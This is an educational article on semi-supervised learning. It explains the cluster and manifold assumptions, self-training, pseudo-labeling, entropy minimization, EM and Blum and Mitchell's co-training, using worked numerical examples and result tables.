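# Consistency regularization, co-training and pseudo-labeling in semi-supervised learning

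## What can unlabeled examples tell a learner?

In semi-supervised learning, a program learns to predict labels from a small labeled set and a larger unlabeled set. It lies between supervised learning, where every training example is labeled with the correct answer, and unsupervised learning, where no example is labeled and the aim is to find structure such as clusters. The basic idea appeared in the 1960s, but the chapter *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, 2006) traces the name's use for this kind of classification to a 1992 paper.

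The main reason to use unlabeled examples is that labeling can take experts a long time. The textbook *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (Zhu and Goldberg, 2009) describes a collection of telephone conversations in which one hour of speech took experts up to 400 hours to transcribe at the level of individual sounds. Linguists spent two years drawing the grammatical trees of 4,000 Chinese sentences. Unlabeled speech and text are easier to get, since anyone can record the radio or collect text from the web.

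### The setting

In spam filtering, an input x is an email, and its label y is +1 for spam or −1 for legitimate mail. Mey and Loog's survey of the theory, *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (2020), sets up the general problem as follows. An unknown probability distribution P generates pairs (x, y). The learner receives n labeled pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), and m more inputs, xₙ₊₁ to xₙ₊ₘ, without their labels. All the draws are independent and come from P, and m is usually much larger than n. The learner then picks one function, h, from a class of candidates that assign labels to inputs.

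The simplest measure of a mistake is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 when h(x) differs from y and 0 otherwise. Its average over P is the risk, R(h) = E[loss(h(x), y)], which is the probability that h mislabels a new example and the error to reduce. Because P is unknown, practitioners can't compute the risk exactly, so they estimate it on labeled examples kept out of training. For example, 12 mistakes on 200 such examples give an estimate of 6%. The lowest risk any function can achieve is called the Bayes error, and it may be above zero because some inputs occur with both labels.

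The task is to learn a mapping from x to y. The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x), where p(x) describes which inputs occur and how often, and p(y|x) describes which label goes with a given input. The m unlabeled inputs are draws from p(x) only. An infinite supply of them would determine p(x) exactly but leave p(y|x) as uncertain as before. Chapelle and colleagues therefore state, as a prerequisite for semi-supervised learning, that knowledge of p(x) must carry information useful for inferring p(y|x). Without this link, unlabeled data bring no improvement over supervised learning and may mislead the learner.

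Mey and Loog add the qualification that unlabeled examples can help even when the input distribution p(x) is unrelated to the labels. The risk is an average over inputs, so it depends on p(x) directly. If the candidates are all straight lines and none separates the classes everywhere, it helps to know where the inputs are concentrated, because mistakes there add most to the risk. Some methods use this, but most of the field relies on a stronger link and assumes something about how labels depend on inputs.

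### How inputs might be linked to labels

All learning from examples assumes some smoothness, meaning that inputs close to each other should have similar labels. Otherwise, a learner could infer nothing from a finite training set about inputs outside it. The semi-supervised smoothness assumption, as Chapelle and colleagues formulate it, applies to points that are close to each other in a high-density region, where inputs are common. Within such a region, a label can pass between distant inputs through a chain of close ones. For example, in a series of photographs of a person's head turning from full face to profile, the first and last have little in common pixel by pixel, but each differs only slightly from the next. A name attached to the first photograph can pass along the series to the last, but only because the unlabeled photographs in between connect them.

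The cluster assumption is a special case: points in the same cluster are likely to belong to the same class. News reports on football share a vocabulary and so form a group, and if a few of them have the label "sport" then the rest probably deserve it as well. The assumption does not require each class to be one compact cluster. "Sport" may consist of separate groups for football, tennis and sailing, and it is enough that none of these groups mixes sport with politics. (A learner would then need a label in each group, which is one reason why very small labeled sets are risky.)

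Low-density separation is the cluster assumption stated in terms of the decision boundary, the set of points where a classifier switches from one label to another. The boundary should run where inputs are rare, because in a dense region it would split a cluster into two classes. Chapelle and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits. A shape exactly on the border between "0" and "1" would look like a very elongated zero, which people hardly ever write. The two formulations are equivalent but have led to different algorithms. Some find clusters and then label them, while others push the boundary away from the unlabeled points.

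The manifold assumption is that high-dimensional data lie on a manifold, which is a curve or its higher-dimensional equivalent, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers, but in photographs of a chair on a turntable, a single number, the angle, determines all of them. These photographs lie on a closed curve in a space of 10,000 dimensions. In high-dimensional spaces, distances between pairs of points tend to become similar and therefore uninformative, and the number of examples needed to estimate a density grows exponentially with the dimension. Measuring distance along the manifold avoids both problems.

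The literature uses two versions of the manifold assumption, which Mey and Loog point out are not interchangeable. The weaker version is that the data lie near a low-dimensional manifold, and the stronger one adds that labels change slowly along it. According to a result the survey reports, knowing the manifold does not improve the best achievable learning rate under the weaker version alone, because a supervised method can adapt to the low dimension without prior knowledge of it.

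Redundant views are a different sort of link, which Mey and Loog single out as the notable exception to the family above. A view is one of several descriptions of the same example, and each is assumed to be enough to predict the label by itself. The lecture slides *Semi-supervised Learning* (2016) use the example of university teachers' home pages. The words "my advisor" in a hyperlink to a page and "I am teaching" on the page itself are both good signs that it is a teacher's home page. An unlabeled page can have both descriptions, so a learner that already trusts the wording of hyperlinks can use such pages to find out which words on the page go with that wording.

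### Two clusters on a line

Zhu and Goldberg illustrate the principle with inputs that are single numbers. There are two labeled examples, a negative one at x = −1 and a positive one at x = 1. Based on these alone, the sensible boundary is halfway between them, at x = 0. A large number of unlabeled inputs form two groups whose midpoint is at about x = 0.4, which shows that the labeled examples were not typical of their groups. If each class forms one coherent group, the boundary should be at about 0.4 instead.

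Suppose the left cluster spreads evenly from −1.2 to 0.3 and the right cluster from 0.5 to 2.0, with half of all inputs and one labeled example in each. The boundary at 0 mislabels the fifth of the left cluster that lies between 0 and 0.3, which is 10% of all inputs. The boundary at 0.4 lies in the empty gap between the clusters and mislabels none.

That calculation depends on all inputs in a cluster having the same label. Suppose instead that the true label changes at −0.45, in the middle of the left cluster. The labeled example at −1 is still negative and the one at 1 is still positive. The boundary at 0.4 now mislabels half of the left cluster, or 25% of all inputs, while the boundary at 0 mislabels 15% of all inputs.

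| Where the true label changes | Error with the boundary at 0 (two labels only) | Error with the boundary at 0.4 (labels and clusters) |
|---|---|---|
| In the gap between the clusters | 10% | 0% |
| At 0 | 0% | 10% |
| At −0.45, mid-cluster | 15% | 25% |

The learner has the same data in every row. More unlabeled examples would locate the gap more precisely, but only more labels or knowledge of the subject can show which row is the real one.

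The table's clusters are unusually tidy. Zhu and Goldberg also ran a simulation with two bell-shaped classes that overlap heavily, so that the Bayes error is 21.2% and the true boundary passes through the densest region. They drew 1,000 training sets, each with one labeled and 99 unlabeled examples per class. Supervised learning, which ignores the unlabeled examples, had an average error of 31.6%. A model that correctly assumed two bell curves reached 30.2%, and its boundary varied less from one training set to the next. A method that linked nearby points and gave them similar labels did worse than supervised learning, with an error of 36.4%, because close neighbors often belong to different classes.

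A fourth method had the lowest error of all, 29.6%, even though it tried to keep the boundary out of dense regions, which was the wrong aim for this problem. Zhu and Goldberg suggest that it benefited from also using the fact that the two classes were about equally large. So an algorithm can succeed for reasons other than its stated assumption. The gains are also modest. Even with the correct model, 198 unlabeled examples removed only 1.4 of the 10.4 percentage points that separated supervised learning from the Bayes error.

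### Probabilities, entropy and altered copies

Modern classifiers usually output a probability for each class rather than a single label, say 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", and training adjusts the model to improve these probabilities. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy. For a target distribution q and a prediction p, it is H(q, p) = −Σ qₖ ln pₖ, summed over the classes k. When the target is a definite label, this reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that label. The prediction above therefore has a loss of −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the photograph shows a cat and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it shows a dog. When the probability of the right answer rises from 0.6 to 0.8, cross-entropy falls from 0.51 to 0.22, so training can use it to find which adjustments improve the model. The 0-1 loss would be a poor guide because it does not change.

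Calculating cross-entropy requires a target, and an unlabeled example has none. One option is to use a pseudo-label, a label that a model assigns and that then serves as a training target. The loss is calculated just as it would be with a true label. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "cat" becomes the pseudo-label, the loss is 0.22 whether or not the picture shows a cat.

Entropy, H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, measures how uncertain a prediction is and can be computed without a label. With two classes, an even split has an entropy of 0.69, a prediction of 0.9 against 0.1 has 0.33, and one of 0.99 against 0.01 has 0.06. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020) describes methods that minimize entropy on unlabeled data. A classifier whose probabilities change gradually is least certain near its boundary, so minimizing entropy on the unlabeled points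 tends to move the boundary away from them and into regions of low density. But entropy doesn't measure correctness, since a prediction of 0.99 for the wrong class has the same low entropy as 0.99 for the right one.

Data augmentation makes altered copies of an input that should have the same label as the original. Shifting a photograph by up to two pixels in each direction gives 5 × 5 = 25 versions, including the unshifted one, and mirroring each of them brings the total to 50. A person has to decide which alterations preserve the label. A mirrored cat is still a cat, but a "6" turned upside down is a "9". Choosing the augmentations therefore adds knowledge about the labels that is not in the unlabeled data, without anyone having to label an example.

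Consistency regularization penalizes a model during training for giving different predictions on altered copies of one input. Ouali and colleagues list mean squared error among the popular ways to measure the difference. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on a shifted copy, with the rest going to "dog", the squared difference is 0.09 for each class, so the mean is also 0.09. Ouali and colleagues again justify the method by the cluster assumption. If empty space separates the classes, a small alteration is unlikely to move an example from one class into the other.

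### Labeling a given set or learning a rule

In transduction, the method labels the m unlabeled inputs in hand and need not label any others. This is enough for an archive that wants to sort 50,000 scanned letters once. In induction, the method returns a function h that labels every possible input. A spam filter needs induction because it must classify emails that nobody has written yet. Zhu and Goldberg compare transduction to a take-home exam, where the student knows the questions, and induction to an in-class exam.

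Vladimir Vapnik, who pioneered transduction in the 1970s, held that one should not solve a harder problem as an intermediate step towards an easier one. Finding a rule for all inputs is harder than finding labels for a few. A transductive method may therefore beat a supervised one because it avoids the harder problem, but it may also do so because it uses the unlabeled data. When Chapelle and colleagues reviewed the evidence, they found ample support for the second explanation and knew of no results that specifically favored the first. Their benchmark did not suggest a systematic advantage for transductive methods either.

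Transduction is common in methods that represent examples as nodes of a graph and pass labels along its edges. Neural networks usually use induction, which means they learn a rule. Ouali and colleagues call induction the more popular of the two.

### Where agreement comes from

The methods differ mainly in which predictions should agree. Self-training takes its targets from earlier predictions by the model or its predecessor. Co-training gives two learners different views of the data, and each supplies pseudo-labels to the other. Several learners can also share one description of the data, and those that agree on an example can label it for one that disagrees. Consistency regularization compares predictions on an example and its altered copies. In teacher-student training, the targets come from a second model, the teacher, which may be an average of the student's past versions. Language-model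 training can sample many answers to the same question and reward the most frequent one.

The slides that use the faculty pages describe agreement as a "proxy for labeled data", but predictions can agree and still be wrong. A filter that marks every email as spam agrees perfectly with its earlier versions and gives the same answer on every altered copy of an email. Labeled examples of legitimate mail are needed to rule that filter out.

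## How does a model learn from its own predictions?

Self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, is a loop of five steps:

1. Train a model on the labeled examples.
2. Predict a label, with a probability, for every unlabeled example.
3. Select the predictions to use as pseudo-labels, for example those with a probability above 0.95.
4. Retrain the model on the labeled and pseudo-labeled examples together.
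5. Return to step 2, and stop when a round no longer changes any labels.

*Understanding the Yarowsky Algorithm* (Abney, 2004) defines this procedure exactly. The original labels never change. Any other example gets its most probable label if the probability is above a threshold, and otherwise is unlabeled in the next round. Training stops when the labels no longer change, a rule that relies on the assumption that the same labels always produce the same model. Neural network training has random elements, so practitioners often stop after a fixed number of rounds instead, or when accuracy on held-out labeled examples stops improving.

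### From signal detection to word senses

*Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (Scudder, 1965) is an early analysis of a machine that detects a fixed but unknown pattern in noise. When a teacher supplies the right answers, the machine converges to the best possible detector. Scudder then replaced the teacher with the machine's own output. This version does not converge to the best detector, but Scudder calculated that it would do almost as well in any practical case.

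*Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) made self-training widely known in language processing. The task was to decide which sense of a word a writer meant, such as whether "plant" meant a living thing or a factory. Yarowsky started with 7,538 unlabeled uses of "plant". He chose one seed word for each sense, "life" and "manufacturing", and labeled the uses that occurred with them. This labeled 82 uses as living things and 106 as factories, and left 98% unlabeled.

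The model was a decision list, a ranked list of rules such as "if 'animal' is nearby, the plant is living". A rule's rank depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two senses, given the clue. A clue that pointed to living plants 99 times in 100 would score ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6. To classify a new use, the model applies only the highest-ranked rule that matches, so it never has to combine overlapping clues such as "animal" and "species".

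The first list, learned from the 188 seed examples, included new clues such as "animal", "equipment" and "employee". The model used these clues to label more examples of "plant", then found further clues in those examples. By the end, rules involving "plant growth", "car" and "union" had replaced the seed words at the top of the list.

Yarowsky also used the fact that a word tends to keep one sense throughout a document. In hand-labeled data this held 99.8% of the time, although only about half of the examples were in documents that repeated the word. The rule could spread a label to other uses in the same document or overrule a doubtful one. The average accuracies on twelve words were as follows:

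| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always choose the more common sense | 63.9% |
| Self-training from two seed words | 90.6% |
| Self-training from dictionary definitions | 94.8% |
| Self-training from clues that a person sorted quickly | 95.5% |
| Dictionary definitions, with the document rule in every round | 96.5% |
| Supervised decision list, without the document rule | 96.1% |

The best self-trained result beats the supervised one only with the document rule, which the supervised model did not have. The fairest comparison is without that rule, where self-training reached 95.5% accuracy and the supervised model 96.1%. That is very close for a method that needed a couple of minutes of human work per word. However, accuracy depends heavily on the seeds. For "sake" (benefit or drink), two seed words gave 59.6%, below the 82.8% from always choosing the more common sense, while dictionary definitions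 gave 95.8%. Although Yarowsky called the method unsupervised, the seeds serve as a small labeled set.

### Why a guess can add information

A model can learn from its own guesses because it uses the same parameters for every example, so training on one example changes its predictions for others.

Suppose a spam filter has a weight for each word. It adds up the weights of the words in an email to get a total z, called the logit, and converts this to a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training on labeled emails has given "prize" a weight of 0.85. No labeled email contained "claim", so its weight is 0. An unlabeled email that contains both words has a logit of 0.85 and a spam probability of 0.7.

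If the filter takes "spam" as the pseudo-label, one training step of size 1 adds 0.3 to both weights. This raises the spam probability of an email that contains only "claim" from 0.5 to 0.57, even though "claim" appeared in no labeled email. The filter learned this from "claim" occurring together with "prize", which is information about the input distribution p(x). If "claim" mostly occurs in emails from insurers, the same step makes the filter worse.

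Training a model on its own guesses adds nothing if examples share no parameters. For instance, if a lookup table has a separate entry for each email, training on a guess can raise the probability it assigns to that label for one email, but its predictions for all other emails stay the same.

Self-training adds nothing if the model already fits its pseudo-labels exactly. For example, a straight line can be fitted to labeled points by least squares, and its values at new inputs can then be used as extra training targets. The line already has the smallest possible error on the labeled points, and its error on the new points is zero. No other line can have a smaller total error, so retraining returns the same line. Self-training needs a difference between the prediction and the target, which a spam filter can create by rounding a predicted spam probability of 0.7 up to the label "spam".

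### Pseudo-labels in neural networks

Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, simplified the loop for neural networks. There are no separate rounds and no selection step. At every weight update, the network takes a batch of 32 labeled and 256 unlabeled images, picks the most probable class for each unlabeled image, and trains on both groups. The loss is

L = L(labeled) + α(t) · L(pseudo-labeled),

where each term is an average and α(t) sets the weight of the pseudo-labels at time t. In the basic version, α is zero for the first 100 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then rises steadily to 3 by epoch 600. Lee found this schedule very important: too high a weight disturbs training even on the labeled data, and too low a weight wastes the unlabeled data.

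Lee tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Pseudo-labels reduced the test error from 21.89% to 16.15% with 100 labels, and from 3.72% to 2.80% with 3,000 labels. Adding a preliminary phase, in which the network learned to restore corrupted images without using labels, reduced the error with 100 labels to 10.49%. Lee did not report results for this phase without pseudo-labels, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the 10.49% result. He also chose the settings using 1,000 other labeled digits, which someone with only 100 labels in total could not have done.

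### What the gradients do at 0.7

Lee described his method as equivalent to minimizing entropy. A calculation for two classes shows how far this is true. The gradient of a loss with respect to the logit z is the rate at which the loss changes as z increases, and training moves z in the direction opposite to the gradient.

For a target probability q, the gradient of the cross-entropy on the logit is p − q. With a prediction of 0.7:

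- A hard pseudo-label has q = 1, so the gradient is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, and training raises the logit.
- A soft pseudo-label equal to the prediction has q = 0.7, so the gradient is zero and nothing changes.
- The entropy has the gradient −z · p(1 − p). Here z = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, so the gradient is −0.847 × 0.21 = −0.178.

The last two results differ even though the entropy is just the cross-entropy between the prediction and itself. This is because a soft pseudo-label stays fixed while the model changes, whereas the target in the entropy changes with the prediction.

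| Prediction | Hard pseudo-label | Fixed soft label | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | −0.49 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 0.70 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.18 |
| 0.90 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 0 | −0.05 |

Hard pseudo-labels and entropy minimization both push predictions toward certainty, so Lee's description is right about the end result. But they push hardest on different examples. A hard pseudo-label has its largest effect when the predicted probability is near 0.51, where the guess is little better than chance. Entropy minimization has almost no effect there and its largest effect at about 0.82. This is one reason methods with hard labels often add a threshold or, like Lee's, introduce the pseudo-labels gradually.

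### Entropy minimization

The argument for minimizing entropy comes from Grandvalet and Bengio's *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004). In ordinary training, a labeled example contributes ln p(y|x), the negative of its cross-entropy, to the score that the classifier maximizes. An unlabeled example could have any label, so it contributes the logarithm of the sum of all the class probabilities, which is always ln 1 = 0. Unlabeled examples therefore have no effect on training unless the modeler adds an assumption.

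The assumption they added is that the classes overlap little. Earlier theory had shown that unlabeled examples carry less information as the overlap grows, so this is the case in which they are worth using. Entropy measures the overlap, and the training objective to maximize becomes

Σ ln p(y|x) over labeled examples − λ · Σ H(p) over unlabeled examples,

where λ controls how much the unlabeled examples count. Grandvalet and Bengio identify self-training with the case λ = 1, though the gradients above show that with hard labels the match is not exact. A smaller λ limits the damage if the assumption is wrong. (Researchers have since used low entropy as a reward for language models.)

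The model also has to be smooth. The objective measures entropy only at the training points, so a flexible model could make confident predictions at all of them while its predicted class changes abruptly in between. Grandvalet and Bengio therefore added a penalty on large weights.

In their first simulations, with two bell-shaped classes in 50 dimensions, the average error was 14.9% with labeled examples alone and 14.1% with entropy minimization. Knowing all the labels would have given 10.4%. They also tested a case where the true boundary cut through the middle of both clusters, which made the assumption false. Entropy minimization then did about as well as training on the labeled examples alone, because cross-validation on those examples set λ close to zero. On photographs of facial expressions, the error fell from 53.6% to 52.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

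### The link to expectation-maximization

Expectation-maximization (EM) is an older way to fill in missing labels. It normally fits a model of the inputs as well as the labels, such as one bell curve for each class. In the E-step, the current model calculates how probable each class is for every unlabeled example. In the M-step, the algorithm refits the curves, counting each of those examples fractionally, say 0.7 in one class and 0.3 in the other. Repeating these steps never lowers the likelihood of the data, but it may lead to a local maximum instead of the highest one.

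EM uses soft labels equal to the model's own predictions. Such labels had no effect in the calculation above, but they do here because the model must also fit the distribution of the inputs. For example, if two classes are modeled as bell curves of equal width and have one labeled example each, at −1 and 1, the boundary is at 0. An unlabeled point at 0.42 then belongs to the right-hand class with a probability of 0.7. Counting it as 0.7 of an example in that class and 0.3 of an example in the other moves the class means to −0.67 and 0.76, and the boundary to about 0.05.

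EM's disadvantage is that it depends on the curves having the right shape. In Grandvalet and Bengio's first simulations, its average error was 15.6%, worse than ignoring the unlabeled data. It did best, though, when there were 100 unlabeled examples for each labeled one. When 2% of the examples were outliers that the bell curves did not allow for, EM did worse than supervised learning at every sample size.

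Classification EM assigns each example to its most probable class instead of giving it fractional labels. Vittaut, Amini and Gallinari (2002), in *Learning Classification with Both Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, removed the model of the inputs. Their algorithm trains a classifier on the labeled examples, labels all the unlabeled ones, retrains on everything and repeats. This is self-training without a threshold, and like EM, it converges to a local maximum. On web pages with 10% of the training set labeled, it reduced the classification error by more than 12% compared with supervised training.

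Abney used a similar argument to explain Yarowsky's algorithm. His objective is the sum over all examples of the cross-entropy between the current labels and the model's predictions, with a missing label treated as an even split between the classes. The algorithm alternates between training the model with the labels fixed and improving the labels with the model fixed, so neither step needs to increase the total. If the model predicts 0.8 against 0.2 for an example, that example contributes 0.92 to the total when unlabeled and 0.22 when labeled with the more likely class. A high threshold would leave the example unlabeled and prevent this decrease, so Abney had to remove the threshold for the proof. He also required that an example, once labeled, always keep some label.

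The proof therefore covers variants of the algorithm, not the version Yarowsky ran. Haffari and Sarkar (2012) extended the analysis in *Analysis of Semi-Supervised Learning with the Yarowsky Algorithm* and showed that some of Abney's variants optimize an upper bound on a different kind of cross-entropy. Like entropy, neither objective measures accuracy.

### Choices within the loop

Hard labels, which keep only the most likely class, always give the model something to learn, but they treat a prediction with 0.51 confidence like one with 0.99. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, found that soft labels, which keep the predicted probability of every class, worked better for image classification. They updated these labels only at the end of each epoch and randomly altered the images, so the targets differed from the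 current predictions and the gradient was not zero. They still added an entropy term to concentrate each prediction on one class and a second term to stop the network from assigning every image to the same class.

Pseudo-labels can be selected with a confidence threshold or a quota. With a threshold, the number of pseudo-labels depends on the model's confidence, so an overconfident model may label nearly everything in the first round. A quota, such as the 100 most confident predictions per round, prevents this but accepts 100 predictions even if they are all doubtful. Setting a quota for each class stops a common class from crowding out a rare one, provided that the quotas roughly match the true proportions. Lee used neither a threshold nor a quota, while later methods such as FixMatch combine hard labels with a high threshold.

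If pseudo-labels are permanent, an early mistake stays in every later training set, where it can produce more mistakes. Yarowsky's algorithm removed a label when its probability fell below a threshold, and the example could later join the other class. Yarowsky reported that this usually corrected early errors, but that a strong misleading clue could persist. To remove such clues, he widened the window of surrounding words once the process converged, and randomly varied the threshold.

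Yarowsky's method rebuilt its decision list from the current labels in each round, so a label that had been corrected no longer affected the list. Lee's network continued training from its existing weights, which still reflected pseudo-labels it had since changed. Restarting a neural network removes that influence but requires a full training run per round. It does not help with a wrong pseudo-label that is still in the training set, because the new network will learn from it again.

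## How do two views of an example replace labels?

In self-training, a model trains on its own pseudo-labels, including the wrong ones. Co-training adds a second learner that uses a different view of each example and may be right where the first is wrong. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) introduced the method for classifying web pages. One view, x₁, is the words on a page, and the other, x₂, is the words in links to that page.

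Co-training assumes that each view is sufficient, so some function f₁ gives the correct label from the first view, x₁, some function f₂ gives it from the second view, x₂, and the two never conflict. The learner knows neither function, but if a candidate for f₁ and a candidate for f₂ give different labels to the same unlabeled example, at least one of them must be wrong. Unlabeled examples can therefore rule out pairs of candidates.

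### The algorithm

Blum and Mitchell start with a small labeled set L and a large unlabeled set U. They move 75 random examples from U to a pool, then repeat the following steps for 30 rounds:

1. Train a page classifier on L, using only the words on each page.
2. Train a link classifier on L, using only the words in the links.
3. Have each classifier label four examples from the pool: the one it most confidently considers positive and the three it most confidently considers negative.
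4. Add these examples to L with their pseudo-labels.
5. Refill the pool with eight random examples from U.

Suppose the task is to find the home pages of university courses, and the link classifier has learned that "course" in a link suggests a course page. It confidently labels a page whose link says "course info". That page contains the words "midterm" and "handouts", which were on none of the labeled pages. In the next round, the page classifier trains on this page and learns that these words indicate a course. It can then recognize other course pages whose links say only "click here" or "fall classes", and from these pages the link classifier learns that "fall classes" also suggests a course page.

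The quota of one positive to three negatives roughly matches the data, in which 22% of the pages were positive. The pool limits how selective the classifiers can be. The results were worse when Blum and Mitchell let them choose from all of U, presumably because the chosen examples were less typical of the data.

Both classifiers' pseudo-labels go into the same set L, so each classifier also trains on its own pseudo-labels. Wang and Zhou (2017) note in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* that many later versions keep two training sets and give each classifier only the other's pseudo-labels, which helps reduce overfitting. They add that if the classifiers never disagree, the process degenerates into self-training.

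### Examples as edges in a graph

Blum and Mitchell explain the value of a second view with a bipartite graph, in which edges only join nodes from two separate groups. Each possible page text is a node on the left, and each possible link text is a node on the right. Each example is an edge joining its page text to its link text. Since each text determines the label, edges that share a node must have the same label. So must all the edges in a connected component, which are those that can be reached from one another through shared nodes.

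The following six examples reduce each description to one expression:

| Example | Words on the page | Words in the link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | syllabus | course info |
| 2 | homework | course info |
| 3 | homework | fall classes |
| 4 | handouts | fall classes |
| 5 | publications | my advisor |
| 6 | research interests | my advisor |

If a person labels example 1 as a course page, example 2 must be one too, because it has the same link text. Example 3 has the same page text as example 2, and example 4 has the same link text as example 3. One label therefore determines the other three, even though examples 1 and 4 have no words in common. Examples 5 and 6 form a separate component, so their classes remain unknown until a person labels one of them.

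Let Pⱼ be the probability that a random example belongs to component j. After m random labeled examples, the probability that none of them was in that component is (1 − Pⱼ)ᵐ. The expected share of examples left undecided is therefore

Σ Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)ᵐ, summed over the components.

If the six examples above are equally common and no others occur, the components have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. One label then leaves, on average, 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 ≈ 44% of examples undecided. A learner that used only the words on the page could pass a label only between examples 2 and 3, which have the same page text.

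| Labeled examples | Undecided with page words only | Undecided with both views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 44% |
| 2 | 61% | 22% |
| 3 | 48% | 12% |
| 5 | 31% | 5% |

The calculation assumes that the learner has already seen every edge. In practice, it sees only the edges in its unlabeled sample, and components merge as more examples arrive. Blum and Mitchell consider a case with N possible page texts and N possible link texts, half of them positive and half negative. All combinations with matching labels are equally common. For N = 1,000, there are 500,000 such combinations, but on the order of N log N unlabeled examples, or several thousand, are enough to connect each class into a single component. Labeling five random examples then leaves 3% of examples undecided on average, compared with 99.5% for a learner that sees only one view.

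The number of unlabeled examples the learner needs depends on the weakest connection within a component. If only one page in 10,000 joins two halves of a component, a sample will need about 10,000 unlabeled pages to include one.

The method is also sensitive to conflicting views. Suppose a professor posts handouts on a personal home page, and a student links to it with the words "my advisor". This page joins the graph's two components, so the label "course page" spreads to examples 5 and 6, where it is wrong.

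Yarowsky's word-sense algorithm also fits this description, with the document as one view of a word and the surrounding words as the other. But whole web pages almost never have identical text, so their graph would consist mostly of isolated edges. A practical learner has to generalize from one text to similar ones, so it will sometimes make mistakes.

### Why one view's mistakes look like noise to the other

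Blum and Mitchell's main theorem is about a weak classifier that uses only one view. The theorem assumes that the two views are conditionally independent, which means that once the label is known, one view carries no further information about the other. For example, course pages that contain "handouts" must have the same mix of link texts as course pages that don't.

The classifier must also be "weakly useful", meaning that it labels a non-negligible share of examples positive and that these examples are noticeably more likely to be positive than a random one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pages are course pages, and the word "handouts" appears on 60 of them and on 40 of the other pages. A classifier that labels a page positive when it contains this word makes 180 mistakes, hardly better than the 200 made by calling every page negative. It is still weakly useful, because it labels 100 pages positive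 and 60% of those are course pages, compared with 20% of all pages.

Now suppose that the phrase "course info" appears in the links to 40% of course pages and 2% of other pages. By conditional independence, these percentages are the same whether or not a page contains "handouts". The link classifier trains on the following pseudo-labels:

| Pseudo-label | Course pages | Other pages | Pages with "course info" in a link |
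|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 60 | 40 | 24 + 0.8, or 25% |
| Negative | 140 | 760 | 56 + 15.2, or 8% |

The phrase is three times as common among the pages with a positive pseudo-label, so the link classifier can learn that it indicates a course. The wrong labels reduce the difference from 40% versus 2% to 25% versus 8%, but they don't reverse it. With enough unlabeled pages, the learner can measure even a small difference reliably.

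The central step in the proof is that the page classifier's mistakes depend on the words on the page but are random with respect to the links. The classifier misses exactly those course pages that lack "handouts", and nothing in the links separates these from the other course pages. For the link classifier, the pseudo-labels are therefore equivalent to correct labels flipped at random, with probability α = 140/200 = 0.70 for course pages and β = 40/800 = 0.05 for other pages.

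Learning is possible as long as α + β is below 1. At exactly 1, the classifier would label the same share of both classes positive, and its labels would carry no information. Blum and Mitchell show that for any weakly useful classifier

α + β = 1 − c(q − p)/(p(1 − p)),

where p is the share of positive examples, c is the share that the classifier labels positive, and q is the share of those that really are positive. In the example, this is 1 − 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.75. Because q is larger than p, the sum is always below 1.

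The theorem also requires that the functions of the second view be learnable despite random label noise. In the standard definition, an algorithm must be able, with high probability, to reach any desired accuracy using a manageable amount of data and computing time. If this condition and conditional independence both hold, a weakly useful classifier and unlabeled data are enough to learn an accurate one, so people need to supply labels only to find the weak classifier.

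But the learner cannot simply minimize disagreement with the pseudo-labels. In the example, a perfect classifier would disagree with 180 of them, while one that called every page negative would disagree with only 100. In an extended version of the paper, Blum and Mitchell solve this by adding the disagreement rate on positive pseudo-labels to the rate on negative ones. The perfect classifier then scores 40/100 + 140/900 = 0.56, and the one that calls every page negative scores 1 + 0 = 1, which is worse. In the iterative algorithm, the quotas of positives and negatives serve a similar purpose, and the results were sensitive to how Blum and Mitchell set them.

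The extended version also allows the views to conflict occasionally, as long as they are conditionally independent in a suitable sense. Suppose both views indicate a course for 18% of pages, neither does for 78%, only the page view does for 2%, and only the link view does for the other 2%. If the page classifier's noise rates add up to 0.75 when measured against its own view, they add up to 0.78 against the link view, so the pseudo-labels are slightly noisier but still usable.

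Conditional independence is harder to do without. Suppose the words "lecture notes" appear in the links to all pages with "handouts" and to no others. The link classifier can then match every pseudo-label, including the 180 wrong ones, and more unlabeled pages would only reinforce the wrong rule.

Blum and Mitchell thought it somewhat plausible that a web page's text and the links to it are independent given the label, because the person who writes a page is usually not the person who links to it. But they noted that their own theorem casts doubt on this. If the two views were independent given the label, they would have only the label in common, and real pages and links share much more. For example, links to a chemistry page often mention chemistry whether or not it is a course page.

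### Course pages at four universities

To test co-training, Blum and Mitchell collected 1,051 web pages from the computer science departments of four American universities. People had labeled all of them by hand, and the task was to recognize course home pages. In each of five trials, Blum and Mitchell set aside 263 random pages for testing. From the rest, they chose three positive and nine negative pages as the labeled set and hid the labels of the other 776. Thirty rounds of co-training then added at most 240 pseudo-labels.

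The page and link classifiers both used naive Bayes, a method that estimates how common each word is in each class and treats the words as independent given the class. A third classifier multiplied their probabilities together. The supervised baselines used the same methods but trained only on the 12 labeled pages.

| Average test error | Page classifier | Link classifier | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
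| Supervised, 12 labels | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Co-training, the same 12 labels | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

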